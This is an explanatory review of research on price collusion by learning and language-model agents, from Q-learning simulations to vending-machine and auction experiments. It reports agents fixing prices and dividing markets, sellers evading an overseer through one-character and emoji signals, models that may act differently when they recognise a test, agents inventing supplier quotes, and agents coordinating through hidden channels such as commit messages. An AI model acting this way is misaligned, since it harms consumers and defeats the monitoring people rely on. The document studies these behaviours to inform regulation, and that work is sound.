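Suppose both lamp shops charge $20, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The agent's estimate for staying at $20 is $5,000, the discounted value of earning $500 a day forever, and its estimate for cutting to $19 is the same. It tries $19 and earns $900 that day. If the rival usually answers a cut with low prices, the best estimate for the new situation might be only $3,500. The bracket is then 900 + 0.9 × 3,500 = $4,050, and the estimate for cutting falls to 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 4,050 = $4,905, so the agent now prefers $20. If the rival had ignored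 the cut and the new situation were still worth $5,000, the estimate would have risen to $5,040, and the agent would have learned to undercut.

The Q-learning formula has no term for the rival, whose behaviour affects the agent only through the agent's own profit and the situation that follows. A lone Q-learning agent in a stable environment is guaranteed to learn the correct values if it experiments enough. When two agents learn at the same time, they keep changing each other's environment, so that guarantee no longer holds and researchers have to run simulations to see what happens.

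### The forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the simulations that started most of the later research. Two sellers each make a slightly different product at a cost of $1 a unit. Every customer buys from one seller or from neither, and seller 1's share of the customers is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

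In this market, a price cut attracts only some of the customers, whereas in the lamp example the cheaper shop gets them all. With 100 potential customers, the competitive price is about $1.47 and earns each seller $22.30 per period. The monopoly price is about $1.92 and earns each $33.75. If one seller stays at the monopoly price, the other can raise its profit for one period to about $41 by cutting its price to $1.66, which reduces the first seller's profit to about $20.

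Each agent chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they had no way to communicate. They consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level, and the average profit gain Δ was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. The rival responded by cutting its price too. Both agents kept prices low for a while, then gradually returned to the old level. The first agent usually lost more during this punishment than it had gained from the cut. The agents had learned by trial and error the same pattern of punishment and forgiveness that cartel theory predicts. The result also held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when there were more sellers, and when the market was uncertain. Klein (2021)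 found a similar pattern of reward and punishment in Q-learning agents that took turns setting prices.

### Objections to the Q-learning results

Agents like these need hundreds of thousands of periods of training before their behaviour settles. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than a thousand years to get through 500,000 periods, and one that changed them every minute would need almost a year. The agent also starts out pricing more or less at random, which would cost a real shop money, and competitors can easily exploit an agent at that stage. A firm could train its agent in a simulation instead, but the simulated rival would have to resemble the real one.

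The agents in the main experiments were also identical and learned together. Giving them different costs or demand does not test what happens when rivals run different software. Later researchers found that the outcome depends on how the agents experiment, how their designers tune them and whether both use the same method.

A deeper objection is that high prices may come from failed learning. An agent that stops experimenting too early might settle on $18 because it tested $17 too little. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reviews this dispute. Abada and Lambin showed that seemingly collusive outcomes can come from imperfect exploration. Den Boer and colleagues examined the algorithm that Calvano's team used and concluded that the simulations did not provide "sufficient evidence" that such agents systematically learn collusive strategies.

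The forced price cut is the best reply to the claim that high prices come from failed learning, because failed learning would not explain why agents retaliate against the cut. But the cut can push both agents into situations they rarely met in training, where their estimates may be poor, which makes the retaliation weaker evidence of a learned strategy. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues also answered critics by distinguishing agents that experiment at random from agents that work through prices mechanically. They reaffirmed that random experimenters learn genuinely collusive strategies. Customers pay the same whether high prices come from failed learning or collusion, but the remedies differ. Better experimentation would fix an agent that had failed to learn, while one that had learned to retaliate would need a different goal or rule.

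A more recent comparison suggests that Q-learning is not typical of learning agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. They ran every pairing, including each method against itself, for ten million periods. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended at the competitive level. One of the methods, PPO, optimises long-run reward as Q-learning does, but it also mostly reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB, which favours prices that it has tried least or that look promising. When UCB played itself, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price customers would pay. Learning agents can therefore collude without exchanging messages, but whether they do depends heavily on the method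 and the market.

### German petrol stations

Field evidence is scarce because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, covers petrol stations in Germany. According to Hartline and colleagues' summary, prices rose markedly where two stations competed and both had replaced manual pricing with an algorithm. Margins did not rise when only one of the two switched, and a station with no local competitor gained nothing. This pattern points to weaker competition, because a lone adopter should also have benefited if the software had simply been better at estimating demand.

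The researchers could not see which stations had bought software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in each station's pricing. The study is good evidence that algorithmic pricing can raise prices in a real market, but weak evidence of how it does so, because the researchers also could not see what the software did. The agents may have learned to punish price cuts, but the stations may equally have bought similar software from one supplier, or the programs may have followed simple rules for matching a rival.

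### Language-model agents in the same market

Language models avoid the problem of slow training because they already contain a good deal of information about prices and competition. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested them in the market that Calvano's team had used. An August 2026 revision adds a newer model and several tests.

Two agents set prices for 300 periods. In each period, each agent read its instructions, its cost, a warning not to price above a ceiling, and a record of the last 100 periods. The record showed both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profits. The agent then wrote plans and insights for its next turn and named a price. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer. The main experiment used GPT-4, which had performed best when the researchers asked several models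 to price as a monopolist.

Both versions of the instructions told the agent that its top priority was to maximise the user's profit in the long run, and both told it to explore different strategies. They differed in what came next:

- The profit wording repeated the goal, adding that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The volume wording allowed risky experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

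Both wordings led to prices and profits above competitive levels in 21 runs each. The profit wording produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to those of a monopolist. Agents given this wording already knew the fact that the other wording supplied. When asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, they consistently answered yes. A legally unobjectionable sentence had changed how they used that knowledge.

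Later tests in the same market allow a rough comparison. The researchers repeated the volume wording with an added instruction to prefer early profits to later ones. They also ran the profit wording on GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) at a high reasoning setting. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) used a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with a plain instruction to maximise profit.

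| Agents | Average price | Average profit per seller | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | $22.30 | 0 |
| GPT-4, volume wording | $1.69 | $28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, volume wording, told to prefer early profits | $1.69 | $28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | $1.79 | $27.19 | 0.43 |
| Small DeepSeek model | $1.67 | $27.36 | 0.44 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | $33.75 | 1 |

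The GPT values of Δ are calculated from average profits over the last 50 periods, while the DeepSeek values are averages over all 300 periods. GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the volume wording but earned less. Its average price was about 70% of the way to the monopoly level, but its profit was only 43% of the way, so Δ alone understates the harm to customers in this case.

The DeepSeek agents started within five cents of the competitive price, so their average is high because they raised prices, not because they started high and stayed there. In theory, impatient sellers find it harder to keep prices up, but telling GPT-4 to prefer early profits made almost no difference.

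Prices also stayed high with random changes in demand and a difference in quality between the two products. In another test, one agent had the profit wording and its rival had the volume wording. Both still charged prices above the competitive level, but the agent with the volume wording charged less and earned more. A firm that chooses the profit wording therefore does well only if its rival's agent behaves similarly.

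Wording also affects how agents bid in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. Competition should push bids up to the full value and leave no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments averaged a profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

### Whether concern about price wars keeps prices high

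An agent may keep its price high because it expects a price cut to start a price war. The GPT-4 agents' written plans offer some support for this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and agents with the profit wording wrote a disproportionate share of them. But these sentences were a small fraction of the more than 88,000 the agents wrote, and a model's written reasons may not be the actual reasons for its choices.

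The researchers therefore returned each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices averaged 3.9 cents higher than the originals, on a product that cost $1. When they inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices averaged 3.8 cents lower. Erasing the notes could have affected prices too, but it would not by itself explain shifts in opposite directions. Concern about price wars is a cause of high prices, although 3.9 cents is a small part of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly levels.

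The agents also retaliated, but mildly. With the profit wording, a ten-cent price cut by the rival was followed by a cut of about one cent in the next period, after allowing for the agent's own previous price. That response would grow to around two cents if the rival kept its price down. With the volume wording, the next-period response was about a fifth of a cent. A seller that knew this could undercut at a profit. These figures average over ordinary price movements, so a deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Still, they suggest that the agents held back from undercutting partly because they expected a worse punishment than their rivals would have delivered.

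This suggests that collusion without messages is less secure between language-model agents than between Q-learning agents, whose punishments were usually severe enough to deter price cuts. It also means that language-model agents can keep prices high without first learning to do so through price wars.

### Dividing products between sellers

Dividing a market without messages should be harder than matching a price. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested market division in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, using two firms that could each make two products. The agents chose quantities, and the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and each firm had a different cheaper product. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

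In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay, fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Neither agent re-entered a market after leaving it. Lin and colleagues interpret this as an implicit understanding that re-entry would bring retaliation.

The arrangement is stable because each firm earns 1,800 per round from a monopoly in its cheaper product, compared with about 1,444 from competing in both. A firm that re-entered the other market would gain at most 200 in the first round, and would lose about 356 in every later round if its rival then returned to competing in both products. Re-entry is therefore unprofitable for any firm with a δ above roughly 0.36. This threshold is much lower than the one for two lamp shops, which is 0.5 even when retaliation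 is immediate.

Differences in cost also gave the agents an obvious way to divide the products, which makes the experiment an easy case for collusion. Some of the specialisation is efficient, because each product comes from the firm that makes it at lower cost. GPT-4.1 still reached a collusive outcome when the costs were 49 and 50, so even a small difference was enough. Many of the six models tested divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers. An agent might also stay out of a market simply because it has stopped experimenting, and no one forced an agent to re-enter to see whether its rival would retaliate.

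### How the same model can compete or collude

The experiments so far all gave the agent a detailed history and asked it for a decision every period. Bichler and colleagues compared this with a cheaper way to use a language model, with Gemini 3 Flash in both cases. Their first kind of agent, modelled on the one in Fish's experiment, read the raw record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and set a price every period. The second kind made a decision only every 25 or 50 periods. It did not see the rival's prices. It read a summary of how its own past prices had performed and returned a set of probabilities, which ordinary software used to draw each price.

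Each kind of agent played against a copy of itself in the market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. The first kind kept prices high, which left consumers with 15% of the available surplus. Prices moved towards the competitive level with the second kind, and consumers kept 95%.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time in the market with two slightly different products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the increase over the competitive level, as did replacing the raw history with a summary. Doing both reduced the increase further, and the complete second design reduced it to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. Each version had only five runs and results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The agents' notes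 fit these results, since almost all of those written with raw histories and visible rival prices discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% of those written with neither.

Agents can thus coordinate through public prices even when none of them uses prices to send a message. A platform could give sellers' agents delayed or aggregated price data, as Bichler and colleagues suggest, but they warn that hiding prices does not always help. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price still followed it upwards, because it kept making sales at higher and higher prices while the rival charged even more. Cost was $0.10, and customers would pay at most $0.36. The market price averaged $0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with almost $0.36 when both agents could see prices. Adding sellers does not guarantee competition either. In a single run with four agents of the first kind, all four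 settled at the highest price customers would pay.

Firms have a reason to adopt these agents even if they don't intend to collude. The second kind earned 71–72% of the total profit against four standard learning methods, mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. A firm might buy such an agent to compete harder, then find itself in a high-price market once its rivals have also bought agents and someone has given the agents fuller price histories. Questions about markets where rivals run different models belong with the discussion of shared software.

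### Auditing a seller's prices for regret

When there is no communication channel to restrict, a regulator could examine the agents' prices. But courts have found that sellers can charge high prices without colluding. Hartline and colleagues propose a test based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have made, with hindsight, by pricing differently while everyone else's prices stayed the same.

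Their version, calibrated regret, takes each price the seller used and asks whether the seller would have earned more by replacing it with some other price on every occasion. If σ is a rule for replacing prices, p_t the price in period t and u_t the profit a price would have earned in that period, then

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Suppose a lamp shop and its rival both charged $20 every day, and the shop earned $500 a day. Charging $19.99 instead would have earned it $999, so its regret is $499 a day and it fails the test. The test deliberately excludes any retaliation by the rival, because giving up profit today to avoid retaliation tomorrow is what sustains collusion. It turns the definition of a competitive firm that Chassang and Ortner use into something an auditor can calculate, and it allows for learning by requiring only that regret shrink towards zero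 over time.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with that of the best single price, but Hartline and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their example, one seller can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. The seller passes the simpler test because no single price would have earned it more, but it fails the calibrated test because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) adds that an opponent can lead a seller that satisfies only the simpler test into posting supracompetitive prices, even if the seller has no private information.

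The audit needs no source code or proof of contact, and a seller can pass whatever its rivals do. But the seller has to experiment with prices and log the probability with which it chose each one, because nobody can observe what an untried price would have earned. The 2024 version requires every price to have some chance of being chosen. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret that the data allow, so a seller could not pass merely because it had never tested a price below $20. Bichler's second kind of agent already produces these probabilities, but an agent that names a single price would need extra software to vary it.

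The test's main weakness is uncertainty about the seller's cost. An auditor who knows only a range of possible costs has to pass the seller if any cost in that range would make its prices look competitive. In the lamp market this hardly matters, because a price of $20 looks competitive only if the lamp costs at least $19.98. It matters much more when products differ. In the market that Calvano's team used, the true cost is $1, but two sellers charging the monopoly price of $1.92 would look competitive if the auditor could not rule out a cost of $1.53. The test also assumes that cost stays constant, and a seller can fail it merely by being bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues accept that such sellers may fail because they can use pricing methods that are known to pass.

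According to the 2025 paper, the audit suggests a per se rule, which a seller with high regret would break without any inquiry into agreement or harm. This would be a large change to US law, which allows a firm to match its rival's price, so legislators would probably have to make it.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

Regret audits use data from a market in which customers may already have overpaid. Riemer and colleagues would instead require AI agents that reason in text to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. They argue that a regulator should assume such agents will collude and leave firms to show otherwise, because neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's written reasoning is reliable evidence of intent. (How far a monitor can trust that reasoning is a separate question.)

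The test would measure an agent's prices and profits in simulated markets. It would have to be secret and change often, or developers would train agents to pass it. Each agent would face copies of itself and rivals known to collude or compete. To pass, an agent would have to price close to the competitive level. A low Δ would not be enough, because extreme overpricing can also produce one. The certificate would cover a fixed template of instructions, and any change to the instructions or the model would void it.

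Some agents might be able to meet this standard. The researchers recorded the DeepSeek model's internal activity when play shifted towards collusion and when it shifted towards competition. They used the difference to build an adjustment that they could apply while the model was running. When they pushed the agents towards competition, the agents charged an average of $1.49, with a Δ of 0.01. The adjustment also worked with three sellers and on other models. But applying it in the opposite direction raised Δ to 0.78, so anyone with access to a certified model's internals could push it back towards collusion.

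The cost of certification depends on how much each certificate covers. Bichler's results suggest that the same model can produce both competitive and near-monopoly prices, so a certificate would have to cover the whole pricing system, including the instructions, the price history, the memory and how often the model is consulted. A certificate for one product and one set of instructions would be fairly reliable, but firms would need a new one whenever they edited a sentence of the instructions. Certifying only the model would be inexpensive but would prove little. Even a narrow test can't include every market an agent will meet, and an agent that recognises the test may compete only while it lasts. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, since its answers and reasoning may not show this.

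### Adding a seller that will not go along

Another approach leaves the colluding agents alone and changes who they compete with. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) analyse a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer and AI agents have settled into an equilibrium at some price, however high. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, which over time does at least as well as the best single price would have done. In the paper, this seller is a person who takes over from an agent, but a regulator or platform could in principle require or sponsor one.

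If there are N sellers, and the one that switches was earning no more than the median profit, the long-run average price cannot exceed (ln N + 1)/N. Here 0 stands for cost and 1 for the most that customers will pay. Converted to lamps that cost $10 and sell for at most $20, the limits are:

| Sellers | Highest average price after one switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | $18.47 |
| 5 | $15.22 |
| 10 | $13.30 |
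| 20 | $12.00 |

A no-regret seller captures a certain share of the market's profit however many rivals it has. In a market of N sellers, one with no more than the median profit cannot have been earning more than 2/N of the maximum before it switched to no-regret pricing. If the price stayed high afterwards, switching would have raised its profit, so the original arrangement would not have been an equilibrium. When M sellers switch, the limit on the price no longer depends on what the others do, and it falls quickly as M grows. The limit is M/e^(M−1) of the maximum, so five such sellers would hold the price of a lamp below $11 in a market of any size.

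The guarantee is almost useless with two sellers, and collusion is easiest in small markets. Bichler and colleagues saw a better result in practice. They had their first kind of language-model agent compete against coin betting, a regret-minimising method that can calculate what every price would have earned. Coin betting priced just below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent stopped charging the high price, and both prices fell to about $0.19, roughly a third of the way from cost to the ceiling.

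Coin betting made money because its opponent was not in equilibrium. In Collina and colleagues' model, a seller gains nothing by switching, so no firm would volunteer and somebody would have to pay one to do it. The seller would also have to remain anonymous, because Collina and colleagues show that the price can stay high, however many sellers there are, if the other agents know who has switched and can adapt their strategies.

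## Private messages between agents

The agents in those experiments could see only prices and sales. A private channel lets agents propose a price in words, promise to keep it and agree on who will sell what, without customers seeing the messages. How much this adds depends on how far the agents would have colluded without messages, so the most useful experiments put the same agents in the same market with and without them.

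### What people write when they collude

Fonseca and Normann made this comparison with students, whose profits rose in markets of every size when they could chat. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, studied which messages help players cooperate. Their subjects played a two-stage game in which cooperating in the first stage made sense if both players understood that cheating would bring punishment in the second. Promises to cooperate helped, but threats to punish cheating helped more, as long as the player would have reason to carry them out. When the researchers replaced free chat with a limited set of messages, players stopped making credible threats, although the set still allowed threats.

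In the lamp market, a seller might propose "let's both charge $20" or threaten "if you go below $20, I'll charge $11 for a week." A rival who is tempted to undercut learns more from the threat, because it specifies the punishment. Language-model agents readily write proposals, but whether they also make threats and carry them out is a better guide to whether their agreements will last.

### Messages in a double auction

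*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model sellers with and without messages. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, sellers set asking prices, buyers set bids, and the auction matched the lowest asks with the highest bids. If a bid was at least as high as the ask, the pair traded at the average of the two. Each agent could trade at most one lot per round.

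In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it at the start of the next round. In another ten, sellers could not message each other. The instructions told sellers to maximise their company's profit and did not suggest using messages to collude.

Sellers that could message each other more often planned to coordinate, according to another model that scored their written reasoning without seeing the messages. They asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices became more alike as the session went on. Sellers that couldn't message each other stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds.

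The effect on actual trades is much less certain. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% confidence intervals ($88.06 to $92.87, and $86.18 to $89.69) overlap. The sellers' combined profit was $451 with messages and $613 without, and those intervals overlap too. Ten sessions of each kind are too few to establish that messages raised trade prices or lowered the sellers' profit.

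If profits did fall, it was probably because sellers asked too much and sold fewer lots. Dividing their total profit by the profit on a lot sold at the average price suggests that sellers sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots when they could send messages and about 79 when they couldn't. This estimate is rough because the average price weights every round equally, regardless of how many lots were sold. On the same figures, buyers gained about $410 in total when sellers could send messages and about $980 when they couldn't. Attempted collusion can therefore cause buyers large losses even when it doesn't raise the sellers' profits.

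Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 clears the market, so a price of $92 may only mean that sellers bargained well. Changing the buyers also affected sellers' profits almost as much as removing the messages did. GPT-4.1 sellers that could send messages earned $603 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran some of the buyers.

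### Pressure from above and an overseer

The researchers then kept the message channel and changed the sellers' circumstances. In one treatment, the instructions included a note in which the company's chief executive said that management was scoring each seller on the average price of its completed trades, and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned".

Another treatment added an overseer, an agent that read every message and scored it for collusion from 1 to 4. Sellers knew about the overseer and had been warned that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. The first time the overseer gave a 4, all sellers were limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session. A final treatment combined the overseer with the pressure from the chief executive.

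| Treatment | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated lots sold (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, pressure and overseer | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With the overseer alone, trade prices fell to about the level of the sessions without messages. Sellers began by discussing prices openly, and the overseer soon imposed the five-character limit. Some then sent a single "~" or "↓", which the others could read as "hold prices" or "lower them", and some used emojis. Their asking prices still drifted apart, plausibly because one character is not enough to agree on a price. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the limit and the warning, which was in the sellers' instructions from the first round.

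When the chief executive pressured the sellers, the overseer made almost no difference to prices. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put satisfying their boss ahead of avoiding punishment. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that each seller may have held out for a high price without coordinating. The scoring rule encourages this, because one sale at $97 produces a better average price than ten at $92. If that is what happened, the company's own instruction caused the harm, and banning messages would have left prices at $96.

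### Agents offered a secret channel

Every seller in the auction had the channel from the start. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would choose to acquire one. They offered an agent in a four-player game a private channel to one other player, described it as secret and unfair to the rest, and told the agent it could decline. If the agent accepted, it picked a partner, and the channel opened only if the partner also agreed.

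When researchers offered a private channel and called it unfair, ten of twelve models accepted every time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the researchers described the same channel neutrally, as private and exclusive, Claude accepted every offer and Qwen accepted 58%. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the channel when it was called unfair and accepted it when it was described neutrally. Under the same neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so they were not simply accepting whatever was offered.

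When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance of the channel instead fell to between 0 and 3% among the larger models, although three of the four smallest still accepted most of the time. A developer who tests agents only with offers that describe the wrongdoing could therefore get a reassuring result, even though a rival proposing to "share market updates" is unlikely to include the warning.

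Some alliances failed because the chosen partner refused. GPT-4.1 always accepted the channel, but only 30% of its acceptances opened one because it usually chose Claude as its partner. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 23% for the same reason. When both parties must consent, an agent that reliably refuses protects everyone else, as does a shop that refuses to make a price agreement with another shop.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested how agents used the channel by having four small models, of seven or eight billion parameters, play the bluffing game *Liar's Bar*. A player puts cards face down and claims they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. In 31 games with the channel open, the allies exchanged 1,869 messages. About 80% revealed the sender's hand, 74% named a player to target and 74% promised not to challenge the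 partner.

The allies largely kept these promises. Their rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, while they bluffed only slightly more often than before. Their average score tripled, from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. The four players also shared the rewards less equally. On a scale where 1 means that all scored the same, equality was 0.60 by the end with the channel, compared with 0.74 in games without it. (Two players with 30 points each and two with 10 would give 0.75.)

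These effects are large, but collusion is easy in *Liar's Bar*. Allies only have to refrain from challenging each other, which puts them at little disadvantage, and outsiders cannot see that they have agreed to do so. The larger models that accepted the channel did not play the games, so the results do not show how well a capable model would use one.

### Proposals without threats

An agreement among traders or sellers is harder to keep than a pact between card players, because each party can gain by breaking it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested whether agents would punish a partner that broke such an agreement. In the paper's main market, several traders privately learn what an asset is worth. Each can profit by trading on that knowledge, but large orders move the price against all of them. Two traders who colluded would each trade about a quarter less than if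 they competed, and their profits would rise by an eighth.

When traders run by Qwen3-8B could send one message per period, 79–84% of their messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat.

The researchers tested whether traders would retaliate when a rival broke from the proposals. They copied a running market and forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a single period. Both versions used the same random draws, so any later difference in the rival's behaviour came from that change. The forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used works similarly, but the copy also shows directly what the rival would otherwise have done. The traders that could exchange messages never responded to the breach. The same model did respond when the researchers instructed it to punish, so the test can detect retaliation.

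A trader that ignored its partner's proposal would therefore have kept the whole gain. The proposals might still raise profits as long as both traders followed them, but they would not deter a trader from testing the arrangement. This fits what Cooper and Kühn found with people, whose threats did more to sustain cooperation than their promises. The language-model traders in Tran and Yu's market also had little extra profit to protect, since without messages they earned no more than competitive profits.

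Threats are not strictly necessary, because an agent can punish without announcing that it will. Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices by trial and error, without exchanging messages. Some trained against a rival that kept undercutting them, and learned to match its cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, these agents earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In four of nine runs, an agent that cut its price by 10% lost money by doing so. Other agents trained against a rival that copied their last price. They earned the same high profits but did not respond to a price cut, so any seller could have undercut them without risk.

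What an agent writes about punishment is also a poor guide to whether it will punish. In a pricing game, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it matched its rivals' price cuts. Several open models also wrote about price wars, in up to 16% of responses, but never retaliated. An investigator can therefore read an agreement between two agents to learn what they proposed, but has to test the agents to learn whether either would enforce it.

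### Agents running simulated businesses

Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations are less controlled, but they give agents more to do than set one price. In Vending-Bench Arena, rival models run machines at the same location for a simulated year, buying stock from suppliers and emailing one another. Nobody tells them to coordinate. In an early case that Futurism describes, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" after the price of bottled water rose to $3.

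Later models used the same channel very differently. Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, then proposed price floors and a division of products anyway.

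The change between the two models suggests that training can affect collusion as much as access to a channel does, though the two also faced different rivals. Opus 5.5 refused to collude but was still dishonest with suppliers, inventing price quotes to get better terms. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in which it met Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and none of the three colluded.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* gives some idea of how message volume relates to collusion. In the company's internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share that concerned coordination was more than twice as high. It therefore sent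 at least twelve times as many coordinating emails but formed only about twice as many cartels. Most of the extra messages probably repeated or maintained arrangements that a few emails could have set up.

A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, describes similar behaviour among auction agents that could chat. They agreed on price floors and took turns winning profitable trades, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. The share of games that scored at least 7 for illegality varied widely between models. For example, it was 75% for Grok 4 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.

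None of these simulations includes matching runs without email or chat, so they cannot show how much private messages raised prices. They do show that many models will use a private channel to fix prices when they have one, and that others won't.

### Private channels within a team

Companies usually want their own agents to talk to each other. Agents on the same side can do a lot of damage if they can't communicate. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, and when the agents had no other means of coordinating, they flooded the system with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117.

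Private messages are dangerous when some agents on a team share a channel that the other agents, or the people in charge, cannot see. *Colosseum* (Nakamura et al., 2026) gave agents a joint task and opened a secret channel between some of them. It measured collusion by how far the team's result fell short of the best possible result. Most models showed some tendency to collude once they had the channel. *Colosseum* also found what it calls "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in their messages to favour their own group but then often chose actions that did the team little harm.

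In the second game that Zeng and Rudzicz used, a private channel harmed a group with a shared interest. Four players gather apples from an orchard, which stops producing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Players can also freeze one another for five steps. After two players gained a private channel, the other two almost stopped cleaning, and their scores barely rose. The most likely reason is that the two with the channel kept freezing them. Equality of rewards ended at 0.67, compared with 0.94 in games without the channel. The players were small models here too, and each played for its own score, so this is weaker evidence about a company's agents, which share an owner but may have separate tasks.

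A company may not know which private channels its agents have. When Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program in different languages, the agents often negotiated their truces in commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, or in text files on the shared machine. Anderson describes a case outside the laboratory in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through unintended channels while hacking another company. An agent that writes code and one that reviews it must share files, so the coding agent could still leave the reviewer a note in those files if their chat window were removed.

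Within a team, then, it makes more sense to ask who can read a channel than whether the channel exists. Anthropic's agents often used those same notes to apologise for sabotage and to ask a person to step in. A company would want to see these messages.

### When a message causes coordination

A message causes coordination if its recipient would have acted differently without it. Switching a whole channel on and off does not quite test this, because some of the effect could come from the instructions that describe the channel rather than from the sellers' messages. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the mere presence of a sellers' channel as a nudge towards collusion. A more precise test would copy a running market, as Tran and Yu do, then deliver the real message in one copy and an irrelevant one in the other, and compare the recipient's next price. Fish and colleagues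 ran a similar test by replacing agents' private plans, and prices moved by about four cents.

Messages are most likely to matter when they contain information the recipient cannot observe. In *Liar's Bar*, a player can learn a partner's cards only from messages. Zeng and Rudzicz also ran games in which allies exchanged no messages but shared a hint to challenge the other players and not their partner. Equality fell from 0.74 to 0.69 with the hint, and to 0.60 when allies could message each other. About a third of the drop therefore occurred with a shared plan alone. The rest may have depended on what the allies told each other during play, although small models may also follow their own promises more reliably than a hint.

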